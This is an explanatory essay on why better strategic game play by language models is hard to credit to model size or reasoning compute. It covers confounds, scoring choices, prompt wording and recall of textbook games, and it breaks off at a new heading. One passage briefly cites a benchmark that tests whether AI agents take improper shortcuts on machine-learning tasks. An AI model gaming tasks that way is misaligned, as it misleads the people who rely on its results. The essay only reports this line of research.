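# Why better strategic play by language models is hard to credit to model size or reasoning compute

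## What has to be explained, and the possible causes

Researchers test large language models, which are programs that generate text, on strategic games, where a player's best action depends on what the other players do. These include card games with betting, auctions, negotiations and games defined by small tables of payoffs. The results interest anyone who might let a model bid, bargain or set prices for them. Newer and larger models tend to score higher, but it is much harder to establish why, because a newer model usually differs from an older one in many ways at once.

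In a hypothetical comparison, a researcher has models A and B play the same games, and A averages 40 points out of 100 while B averages 60. This 20-point difference is a strategic gain, meaning any rise in a model's score on games where the best action depends on what others do. B is ten times larger than A, came out a year later, and had far more reinforcement learning (training by reward). The researcher also let B write 8,000 tokens of reasoning before each move, against 500 for A. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that models read and write. A report could credit the 20 points to size or to reasoning, and the scores would fit either explanation equally well.

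### Payoffs, dominance, equilibrium and depth

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025), include a version with these payoffs among their test games, the row player's payoff standing first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
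|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. It therefore dominates cooperating, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. The same is true for the other player, so two players who reason this way get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. In some games, players can reach equilibrium only by choosing at random. In rock-paper-scissors, each player has to pick each move with probability one third, because an opponent could exploit any other mix.

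A model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma may understand the argument for defecting but have a disposition to cooperate. Training that made a model less accommodating would bring its choices closer to equilibrium without improving its reasoning.

The prisoner's dilemma also requires no prediction of the other player, because defecting is better whatever the other player does. Prediction is needed in the two-thirds beauty contest, where each player names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and a guess of 66.7 always does at least as well as a higher one. If all players see this and stay at or below 66.7, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and repeating the argument lowers the limit to 29.6. Repeating it indefinitely leaves only 0, which is the equilibrium.

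People rarely start there, and economists describe their guesses by levels. A level-0 player picks without thinking about the others, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects a crowd of level-0 players and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects level-1 players and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player expects level-2 players and picks 14.8. The guess at level k is 50 × (2/3)^k. Level-k depth counts the steps of "what will they do, given what they expect" reasoning that a choice reflects.

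Reasoning through more steps does not always produce a better guess. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives the average human guess in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment as 36.7. Two-thirds of that is about 24.5, so a level-2 guess of 22 would have done well in that group, and the equilibrium guess of 0 would have done badly. If a model's training text discusses the contest, a guess of 22 is also weak evidence that the model reasoned through two steps, because it can reproduce the number without doing so.

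### How a model is made and run

A language model is a large network of numerical weights, or parameters, and its size usually means its parameter count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set those weights in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a vast amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The computation grows roughly with the parameter count multiplied by the number of training tokens, so two models can require the same computation to pretrain even if one is twice as large and was trained on half as much text.

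All later training is called post-training. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of requests with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text, as a purely pretrained model might. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger and usually larger "teacher", sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. The reward can be based on human preferences or, for tasks with right or wrong answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check.

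When run after training, many current models write reasoning tokens, which are units of text produced while working toward a final answer. A thinking budget is a limit or effort setting that controls how many they use. According to the same report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone. Knowing only that B is larger than A is therefore not enough to conclude that size explains B's score.

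Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, reproduced the sequence at small scale with chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then trained them on written-out lines of possible play. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. They kept the positions in the training, puzzle and test sets separate and ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. They chose chess partly because ordinary pretraining data are so vast and uncontrolled that it is hard to tell whether a behaviour comes from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

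### What "scale" and "reasoning compute" can mean

"Scale" can refer to parameter count, the amount of pretraining text, pretraining compute or total training compute. These often rise together, but they don't have to. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks even though its final training run probably used less compute. It attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. In its rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training.

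A newer model isn't necessarily larger, either. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5* announcement, the company built this coding model on the same open checkpoint, or saved set of weights, as Composer 2 and improved it with further training.

Even "training compute" has no settled definition. Epoch AI excludes the experiments that precede a final training run from its figures, and it asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data. A small distilled model can get much of its ability from a larger model that took a great deal of compute to train.

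"Reasoning compute" is even more ambiguous, because people use it to mean both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute a trained model uses on each question.

| Quantity | Time of spending | Effect on the weights | What can vary within one total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | Before release | Sets them | Parameters, amount of text |
| Reinforcement learning compute | Before release, after pretraining | Changes them | Attempts, updates, scoring |
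| Compute at the time of answering | On every move | None | Length of reasoning, number of attempts, search, tool calls |

Reinforcement learning used to take little compute compared with pretraining, but xAI reports that it ran this stage for its Grok 4 model "at pretraining scale". The same total can also be split in different ways. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides it into generating attempts, updating the model and evaluating the results. A larger model uses more compute per token, so if A and B received equal amounts of reinforcement learning compute, B, which is ten times larger, would have had fewer attempts or fewer updates.

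*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) supplies a usable definition for the last row of the table: additional, controllable computation while the pretrained parameters stay frozen. Token counts are a poor way to compare this computation across models, because a token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model, and training changes how much a model gets done per token. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. One OpenAI model needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025, and a later one needed about 5 million that December.

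### Confounds and the causal picture

A confound is something that changes together with the suspected cause and could produce the same gain. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) applies the idea to a dispute over whether models learn some types of language less well than others. Earlier experiments differed in vocabulary size, training data and choice of languages, any of which could have caused the effect. The paper's remedy is to compare pairs of models that share their language, architecture, test set and tokenization method but differ in one chosen respect.

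A and B are nothing like such a pair, because release date and developer influence almost all the inputs that can affect the score. A later date brings more recent training text, which may contain published test games and their solutions. It also tends to bring better data filtering, improved training methods, more reinforcement learning and larger thinking budgets. The developer chooses the model's size, data, teacher model if there is one, rewards and default settings, and its training also shapes dispositions such as willingness to cooperate. Because the inputs share these two causes, any one of them can rise with the score across many models without affecting it.

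Recall of familiar games is another serious possible explanation for better play. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* that a model which recognised familiar games succeeded on only 34% of anonymous payoff tables with two actions per player, and on 2% of those with five.

Some inputs affect others. Epoch AI agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of reasoning, because the training enables a model to use them productively. Reinforcement learning therefore raises the score partly through longer reasoning. Limiting models A and B to 500 tokens each removes one difference between them, but also blocks part of the effect of B's training.

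Simple algebra shows how little the original comparison can settle. Write N for parameters, D for pretraining tokens, R for reinforcement learning compute and T for reasoning tokens, and suppose that each adds to the score in proportion to its logarithm:

gain = a·Δlog N + b·Δlog D + c·Δlog R + d·Δlog T

The researcher has one measured gain and four unknown coefficients, so infinitely many combinations of values fit. Data from more models helps only if the four inputs vary separately. If every new generation multiplied all four inputs by ten, the researcher could estimate only the sum a + b + c + d, however many generations there were.

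The equation is also too simple, because it assumes that each input adds the same amount whatever the others are. Shen and colleagues found otherwise in chess: models with more pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning. Suppose the researcher could build the two models missing between A and B, with these invented scores:

| | Little reinforcement learning | Much reinforcement learning |
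|---|---|---|
| **Small model** | 40 | 48 |
| **Large model** | 44 | 60 |

Size adds 4 points in the left column and 12 in the right, so the share of the 20-point gain due to size depends on how much reinforcement learning the models had.

Researchers who cannot build the missing models sometimes adjust for confounds statistically. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), which relates model size to agreement with human moral preferences, acknowledges that size correlates with computational budget, architecture and training methods. As a check, it added release date to a statistical model that already used size to predict the scores. The fit did not improve (p = 0.76, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as evidence of an effect), but it did improve when reasoning capability was added next (p = 0.007). The check is useful, but release date is only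 a proxy for the changes that came with it, and failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none.

Researchers get firmer answers when they control the training. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of how well models predict the way people read Chinese, trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens. Outsiders can't do this with the leading commercial models, and developers often disclose little about how they made them.

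### Three recent answers, and an order of work

Teo found that depth in the beauty contest generally rose with size within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, though the 3-billion and 32-billion-parameter models were exceptions. Jia and colleagues tested 22 models from many developers and concluded that size is "not the sole factor", because smaller models sometimes matched or beat larger ones. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) had twelve models play 50 program-generated card games and found that larger, newer, reasoning-capable models did best. All three findings can be true, because Teo compared models within one family, while the other two teams let size, date, developer and training vary at once.

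The best place to start explaining a gain like B's is the score, because a score that mixes reasoning with disposition leaves it unclear what improved. The next step is to check for recall. Textbook games such as the prisoner's dilemma appear widely in training text, so the gain has to hold up on generated games, which a program produces for the test and whose solutions the model is very unlikely to have seen. It is worth comparing sizes within one model family only after these checks, and then varying the thinking budget on fixed weights. Reinforcement learning is harder to isolate because it changes both the weights and the length of reasoning, so it makes sense to study it after those two comparisons. Fitting a trend across a few closed models, whose weights and often sizes are secret, comes last because it controls for the least.

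## Choosing a score that measures strategic reasoning

The 40 and 60 points of models A and B could stand for very different things. Researchers who test models on games mostly use five kinds of score, and each can rise without any improvement in reasoning:

| Score | What it measures | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Points earned | Choice of opponents, disposition |
| Win rate | Share of games won, or a rating derived from it | Weak or faulty opponents, small samples |
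| Distance from equilibrium | Gap between a model's choices and the equilibrium | Memorised or miscalculated equilibria, random play |
| Level-k depth | Steps of reasoning that a choice implies | Learning from earlier rounds, several depths leading to one choice |
| Quantal response precision | How strongly choices favour higher payoffs | Payoff units, sampling settings, goals other than payoff |

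The wording of the instructions can move all five, and so can the treatment of illegal or missing moves.

### Opponents and missing moves

Payoff is the most natural score, but it depends heavily on who the opponents are. Suppose that two players enter ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs given earlier. One always defects. The other plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. They earn these totals:

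| Opponent | Always defecting earns | Tit-for-tat earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | 30 |
| Always defects | 10 | 9 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 14 | 30 |

Against the first two opponents, the defector averages 30 points and the tit-for-tat player averages 19.5. If the researcher replaces the unconditional cooperator with a tit-for-tat opponent, the defector's average drops to 12 and the tit-for-tat player's stays at 19.5, so the ranking reverses even though both players keep the same strategies.

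Matches between copies of one model need separate treatment. Za, Panos and Čuhel's *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that apparent self-recognition came from inferring that the other player's policy was correlated with the model's own. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose policy was correlated with theirs as with a copy. This can be sensible, because two players who are sure to choose alike do better by cooperating. A model's average payoff can therefore shift with the share of its games that are against itself.

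Win rates also depend on the opponents, and they can be inflated when software fills in an opponent's moves. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier study of 1,855 games among seven models. They had capped each answer at 1,024 tokens. Some reasoning models reached the cap before writing a visible answer, and the software silently filled in a fixed move. In a bluffing game, this happened on 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 recorded turns and on 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's. Wins against these filled-in moves added 43 to 176 points to the other models' ratings. After Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed the affected games and two models, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrank from 626 points to 136.

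The fixed moves sometimes made a model look good. An empty answer counted as defection in the prisoner's dilemma and as the equilibrium bid in an auction, so a model that had not answered in the auction appeared to bid perfectly. If a later study raised the cap, the same model's score could rise or fall sharply.

When a model doesn't give a valid move, researchers can leave that turn out of the score or count it as wrong. Suppose model A gives a valid move on 80% of turns and model B on every turn, and 60% of each model's valid moves are right. Leaving out the missing moves gives both models 60%. Counting them as wrong gives A 48%, so B appears 12 points better. Reporting both scores, along with the share of valid moves, shows that the whole difference comes from B answering more often.

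Small samples are also a problem for win rates. A 50-point gap on the rating scale that Pechon-Elkins and Chun used corresponds to winning about 57% of games. They calculated that confirming such a gap from one pairing alone would take 356 games, but each of their pairings had only 10 to 18 games of each type.

### Equilibrium, depth and precision

Distance from equilibrium does not account for how opponents actually play, so it penalises a good guess of 22 in a beauty contest among ordinary people. It can also reward a player that does no reasoning, such as a random number generator, which is exactly at equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. Its accuracy also depends on how well the researcher has solved the game.

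Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to correct such a solution. In their bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one, which the opponent can challenge. Their first release gave an equilibrium bluffing rate of 34%, but they had calculated it from the wrong payoffs. In an exact equilibrium of the game with the correct payoffs, players holding 3 or less bluff two-thirds of the time. The recorded bluffing rate for those numbers had drifted to about 34% by the last two rounds, which looked like convergence to the equilibrium in the first release. But the recorded rate was lowered by filled-in moves, which were never bluffs. Among genuine answers, it was about 52%.

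Estimates of level-k depth often come from turning the formula for beauty contest guesses around. A guess g implies a depth of

k = ln(g/50) / ln(2/3)

A guess of 1, for example, gives a depth of 9.6. A guess of 0 has no finite depth, although a model can produce it just by repeating a well-known answer. Small differences between low guesses also become large differences in depth, so a few low guesses can dominate an average.

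Quantal response precision starts from the idea that players make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. The model chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λU(a)) / Σ exp(λU(a′))

where U is the expected payoff, the sum runs over all available actions, and λ is the precision. If one of two actions pays 2 points more, a player with λ = 0 picks it half the time, one with λ = 1 picks it 88% of the time, and one with λ = 2 picks it 98% of the time. Jia and colleagues fitted a version of this formula to the choices of the language models they tested.

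The fitted λ depends on much more than reasoning. Multiplying every payoff by ten divides λ by ten. It also changes with the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and with what the researcher assumes the player wants. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's repeated prisoner's dilemma, genuine answers were cooperative 89% to 95% of the time, yet λ was at or almost at zero for every model with usable data. The formula can't represent a deliberate preference for the action with the lower payoff, so steady cooperation gets the same λ as coin-flipping. In the bluffing game, λ ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. However, a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as λ did, so this ranking is weak evidence about reasoning.

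### Ability and disposition in a study of 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that ability and disposition can vary separately. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 well-known games, in 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds. Each prompt stated the rules, the number of rounds and everything that had happened so far, and used neutral letters instead of words such as "cooperate".

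Scores for strategic depth ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.11. Cooperation varied more widely, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time on average in experiments with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso's explanation is that models learn similar game-theoretic skills from pretraining, and each developer's later training shapes how cooperative they are.

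If the score were closeness to equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano would far outscore Claude Opus 4.6, but the difference would be almost no evidence of which model reasons better. The last round shows the problem more clearly, because defecting always earns more when there are no later rounds to affect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds and no tenth rounds, so it was evidently using the fact that the game was ending. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56% of ninth rounds and 57% of tenth rounds. Affonso suggests that Opus values cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may not apply the end-of-game argument. Asking Opus separately which action would earn it more in the last round would help distinguish these explanations.

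Affonso measures variation in depth and cooperation differently, which makes the contrast between them look larger than it is. For cooperation, Affonso divides the highest rate by the lowest and reports a 48-fold difference, which is that large mostly because one model's rate is close to zero. For depth, Affonso uses the coefficient of variation. The 25 published cooperation rates have a coefficient of variation of about 0.52, which is still almost five times the figure for depth.

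The depth score is also an imperfect measure of ability. Affonso lists its ingredients but gives no formula for combining them. Two of its five games are centipede games, in which players take turns either ending the game for a slightly better payoff or passing. The game-theoretic solution is to end the game at once, so a model that passes because it is cooperative loses depth points. Two more are beauty contests in which models see all earlier rounds, so their guesses can fall because they learn from those rounds. The study matched players in pairs, and if only two took part in each contest, a model didn't need to predict its opponent's guess, because the lower guess always wins. For example, with guesses of 0 and 60, a target of two-thirds of the average is 20, which is closer to 0.

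The fifth is the 11–20 game, which Affonso describes inconsistently. Two players each request between 11 and 20 dollars. If the requests total 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise only the lower request is paid, and equal requests are split. But two requests of at least 11 always total at least 22, so the first rule never applies. Affonso gives 15 each as the equilibrium, but a player who expects the other to request 15 can request 14 and receive all of it, instead of half of 15. The same argument applies to every amount above 11, so the actual equilibrium under these rules is 11 each.

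The original game is different. In Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, all players receive what they request, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Someone who expects 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so each request matches a depth of reasoning. There is no equilibrium in which both players make a fixed request. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, they randomise:

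| Request | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 108 students | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |

Each of these requests earns 20 on average. For example, a request for 17 earns 17 plus a 15% chance of the bonus, and that chance is worth 3 on average. Most of the students chose 17 to 19 and usually explained their choices as one to three steps of reasoning. Those who chose 11 to 16 often said they were guessing, so even in this game a low number is poor evidence of deep reasoning.

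Affonso's description of the three public goods games has a similar problem. Four players contribute up to 10 tokens each, and the total is multiplied by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3 and shared equally. Even at 0.8, players who all contributed 10 tokens would each get back 8 and lose 2, yet Affonso calls full contribution the social optimum. In the standard game, each token contributed returns 0.8 to every player, so each player would get back 32. These are three of the ten games used to calculate the cooperation rates. The data are unaffected if only the written descriptions are wrong, so anyone who relies on these scores should first check the rules in the released code.

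### Testing the trends in cooperation

Affonso concludes that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning capability or generation. The table cited as support gives averages and ranges by developer, but no comparable figures for the other three factors. Across the 25 published cooperation rates, differences between the seven developers account for about 40% of the variance. If the rates were sorted at random into seven groups of the same sizes, differences between the groups would account for 25% on average, so this is fairly weak evidence.

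Splitting the models into just two groups, by how they were tested, explains nearly as much of the variance in cooperation. Affonso tested 16 mostly cheaper models against each other, against themselves and against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. The nine frontier models played only against fixed programs, with one trial per combination. This split accounts for about 36% of the variance, compared with 4% for a random split into two groups. The groups differ in both model tier and opponents, so the data cannot show how much each contributes.

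This matters most for the Claude models. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at about 40%, and the four larger Claude models at 69% to 72%. Affonso sees a sign that cooperation rises with capability. But the opponents of Claude Opus 4.6 had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, and those of Haiku only 50% of the time. Both models respond strongly to this:

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
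|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% |

These figures imply that, from the second round on, Opus cooperated 68% of the time and Haiku 37%. Haiku's rate would have been 51% if its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, and Opus's would have been 49% if its opponents had cooperated only as often as Haiku's. Between 14 and 20 points of the 31-point gap are therefore associated with differences in the opponents' previous moves. Some of that may still be due to the models themselves, because tit-for-tat cooperates more with a more cooperative player.

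The supplement does not remove this problem. Its overall rates pool the two designs. Its trends across generations use rates calculated within each design, but each model took part in only one, so Haiku and Opus still have different opponents. A fairer comparison would use only the games against fixed programs, which both designs include, and only the combinations that both models completed. The second restriction is necessary because even the frontier models completed different numbers of cooperation trials, from 56 to 90.

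The fall in OpenAI's rates, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, mixes generations with size tiers:

| Generation | Mini | Nano | Full-size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.5% | 15.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 | 6.3% | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.3 | – | – | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 48.4% |

Cooperation falls within both the Mini and Nano tiers, so tier alone doesn't explain the decline among small models. The decline doesn't extend to the full-size models, where GPT-5.4 is almost back at the level of GPT-4.1. Reasoning training may also have contributed to the decline. Affonso lists GPT-5 Mini as a model without thinking, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun treat it as a reasoning model and found that it used up its token limit on hidden reasoning.

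Affonso also says that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. GPT-5 Mini defects less than twice as often as GPT-4o Mini, at 94% compared with 50%. The 33-fold figure is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

The trend is clearer for Google's Flash models, which all played in the larger design. Their cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. The trend does not extend to Google's Pro models, since Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 35.7%.

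### Games in which each depth has its own answer

To measure ability apart from disposition, a researcher can tell the model what to maximise and how its opponent thinks, so that only one action is correct. This still fails if different depths of reasoning lead to the same action. Suppose two players must divide 10 items and get nothing if their claims total more than 10. If a level-0 player claims 7, a level-1 player does best by claiming 3, and a level-2 player, replying to that, does best by claiming 7. A claim of 7 could therefore come from either level 0 or level 2.

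Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, call a game level-k distinguishable up to depth K if every depth from 0 to K implies a different action. The definition needs a limit because, in a game with a finite number of actions, greater depths must eventually repeat an action. K also limits the depth of reasoning the game can measure, so a game that separates only two depths can't reveal an improvement from depth three to depth six.

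They built four such games. In one, a modified 11–20 game, two players each choose a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points, plus 24 for choosing exactly 2 less than the opponent or 8 for exactly 1 less. A level-0 player chooses 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, which earns 92 points, compared with 77 for 69 and 70 for 70, so a level-1 player chooses 68. Each further level lowers the choice by 2, reaching 50 at level 10. The other games are an all-pay auction, where both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12 points; a game where players make competing demands on 20 points; and a new game called Ring 11–20.

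A model could solve the first three games by working out one step and continuing the pattern, without repeating the reasoning. Ring 11–20 guards against this. Five players sit in a ring, and each chooses a number from 1 to 20. Each player receives that many points, plus 10 if the number is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's and 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. From level 0 upward, the correct choices begin 20, 17, 14, 11. Subtracting 3 again would give 8, which earns 18 points, but choosing 18 earns 21, so the correct choice at level 4 is 18. The sequence returns to 20 at level 10, so this game separates depths only up to 9.

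Zhang and Sarkar instructed four models to play as rational players and described an opponent at each level from 0 to 9, so that the correct replies were at depths 1 to 10. The table shows the share of exactly correct replies, with the share that fell within one level in brackets:

| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Demand game | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% (99%) | 54% (100%) | 49% (91%) | 41% (98%) |
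| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91% (96%) | 93% (100%) | 84% (94%) | 86% (98%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89% (97%) | 88% (96%) | 88% (90%) | 71% (81%) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90% (100%) | 91% (100%) | 87% (89%) | 87% (89%) |

Three of the models could follow such reasoning to a depth of about ten when told how deep to go. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks much weaker when only exact answers count, but about as good as the best when answers can be off by one level. Its individual steps were correct, but beyond depth 4 it usually stopped one step early.

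Even that may be an effect of the prompt's wording. For depths 1 to 4, the prompt describes the opponent in ordinary language, such as "a basic strategic thinker". From depth 5 on, it names the level, as in "Your opponent is Level 5". Sonnet's errors begin where the wording changes, and Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of depth. Sonnet might have played as a level-5 player instead of responding to one.

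All-or-nothing scoring also exaggerates small improvements. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets the whole task right 35% of the time. At 95% per step, this rises to 60%. A 25-point gain in the strategy score can therefore come from a 5-point improvement in accuracy per step. Scoring the steps as well as the final answer shows how much that accuracy changed.

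In a second test, the models got no description and instead saw 30 of the opponent's past choices. Accuracy collapsed in two games, which Zhang and Sarkar interpret as a failure to infer the opponent's level. The scoring may be at fault. The past choices came from a quantal response formula and so included mistakes, but the answer key assumed an opponent who made none. Applying their formula to a level-1 opponent, at the highest precision they used, gives these replies:

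| Game | Reply scored as correct | Reply that earns most | Exactly correct | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 66 | 66 | 81–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 2 | 3 | 10–18% | 78–90% |
| Demand game | 18 | 15 | 1–3% | 1–6% |

The accuracy figures cover all opponent levels. In the demand game, the answer key marks 18 as correct, but 18 would earn about 5.9 points on average and 15 would earn about 10.5, because the opponent often demands less than 19. Accuracy is high where the answer key agrees with the best reply and close to zero where they differ by three. Where they differ by one, the models' answers are mostly off by one. Models that followed the instruction to maximise their payoff would produce this pattern. Scoring each reply by its expected payoff against the choices the model saw would avoid penalising those models.

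### How far wording alone moves the result

Two robustness audits by one team show that presentation can matter more than the choice of model. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) paired identical models in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Every prompt told the model that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, but this description was written as plain prose, a descriptive list or a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with plain prose and 23% of the time with the list. This 75-point difference is larger than the range across Affonso's 25 models.

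The largest effects of each kind of change on cooperation, in percentage points, were:

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek v3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the player description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Each condition had 30 runs, and the last two effects for Gemini were not statistically significant. The size of the effect also depends on the opponent. Against fixed programs, switching from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of only 27 points. The change was larger between two copies of the model, which can push each other into lasting cooperation or defection and so magnify a small initial difference. The effect was also larger between copies for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek.

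Payoffs also change with the format. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier results from the same design. Against an opponent that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with plain prose. That is the full difference between always cooperating, which earns 3 points per round, and always defecting, which earns 5.

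Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that wording can also change how two models compare. In their bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8% of low numbers under the original instructions, and on 65% to 67% under two rewritten versions with the same incentives. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 58% and 59% under all three. Claude therefore seems far more willing to bluff than GPT-4o-mini under the original wording, but slightly less willing under the other two. Only the original used the word "bluff", and the rewritten versions also showed the range of legal claims more prominently, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

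The best protection is to test both models on several wordings of the same game. Suppose A scores 40, 58, 42, 61 and 45 on five versions, while B scores 60, 61, 59, 62 and 60. The first version alone gives the original gain of 20 points, but the average gain is only about 11. A almost matches B on two of the five versions, which means that much of B's advantage comes from its consistency across wordings.

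## Ruling out recall of textbook games

A language model can score well on games it could not have worked out for itself if its training data included those games, their solutions or close variants. This is called contamination. Averaging scores over several wordings of a game makes a comparison depend less on any one prompt, but it doesn't correct for contamination, because the model may have already learned the solution to the game that every wording describes.

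### How solutions enter a model

The most obvious way for a model to learn the solutions to well-known games is from pretraining text, which Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, says includes textbooks, research papers, exam answers and online walkthroughs. Teo argues that a model retrieves and recombines this material instead of computing an answer from the payoffs. The argument is theoretical, and Teo proposes tests but does not run them. Teo cites a study by Kitadai and colleagues (2024) of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Models that were better at reasoning played closer to the theoretical solution, but better recall of the textbook answer would have had the same effect.

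Instruction data can also contain solutions that are hard to filter out. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take improper shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reviews how this happens. Training sets sometimes contain test items word for word. A paraphrased item gets past software that looks for matching strings, and a dataset derived from a benchmark can pass on its content without copying its text. In distillation, a student model trained on a teacher's worked answers may also learn solutions that the teacher had memorised.

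Reinforcement learning needs no written solutions. A model that plays a game thousands of times and earns a reward for winning can learn good moves from its own attempts, as Shen and colleagues' chess models did with puzzles. A model trained this way on the test games would become unusually good at them. Test results can also influence a model without entering its training data. If a developer repeatedly checks versions of a model on the same test and keeps the best one, the selected versions gradually become fitted to that test.

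Developers can search for overlap between training data and test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similarities in meaning. That search covered only those tasks, so it would miss a solution in the model's pretraining data. Outsiders usually don't have the training data, so they have to detect recall from the way a model plays.

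### Why recall can look like scaling

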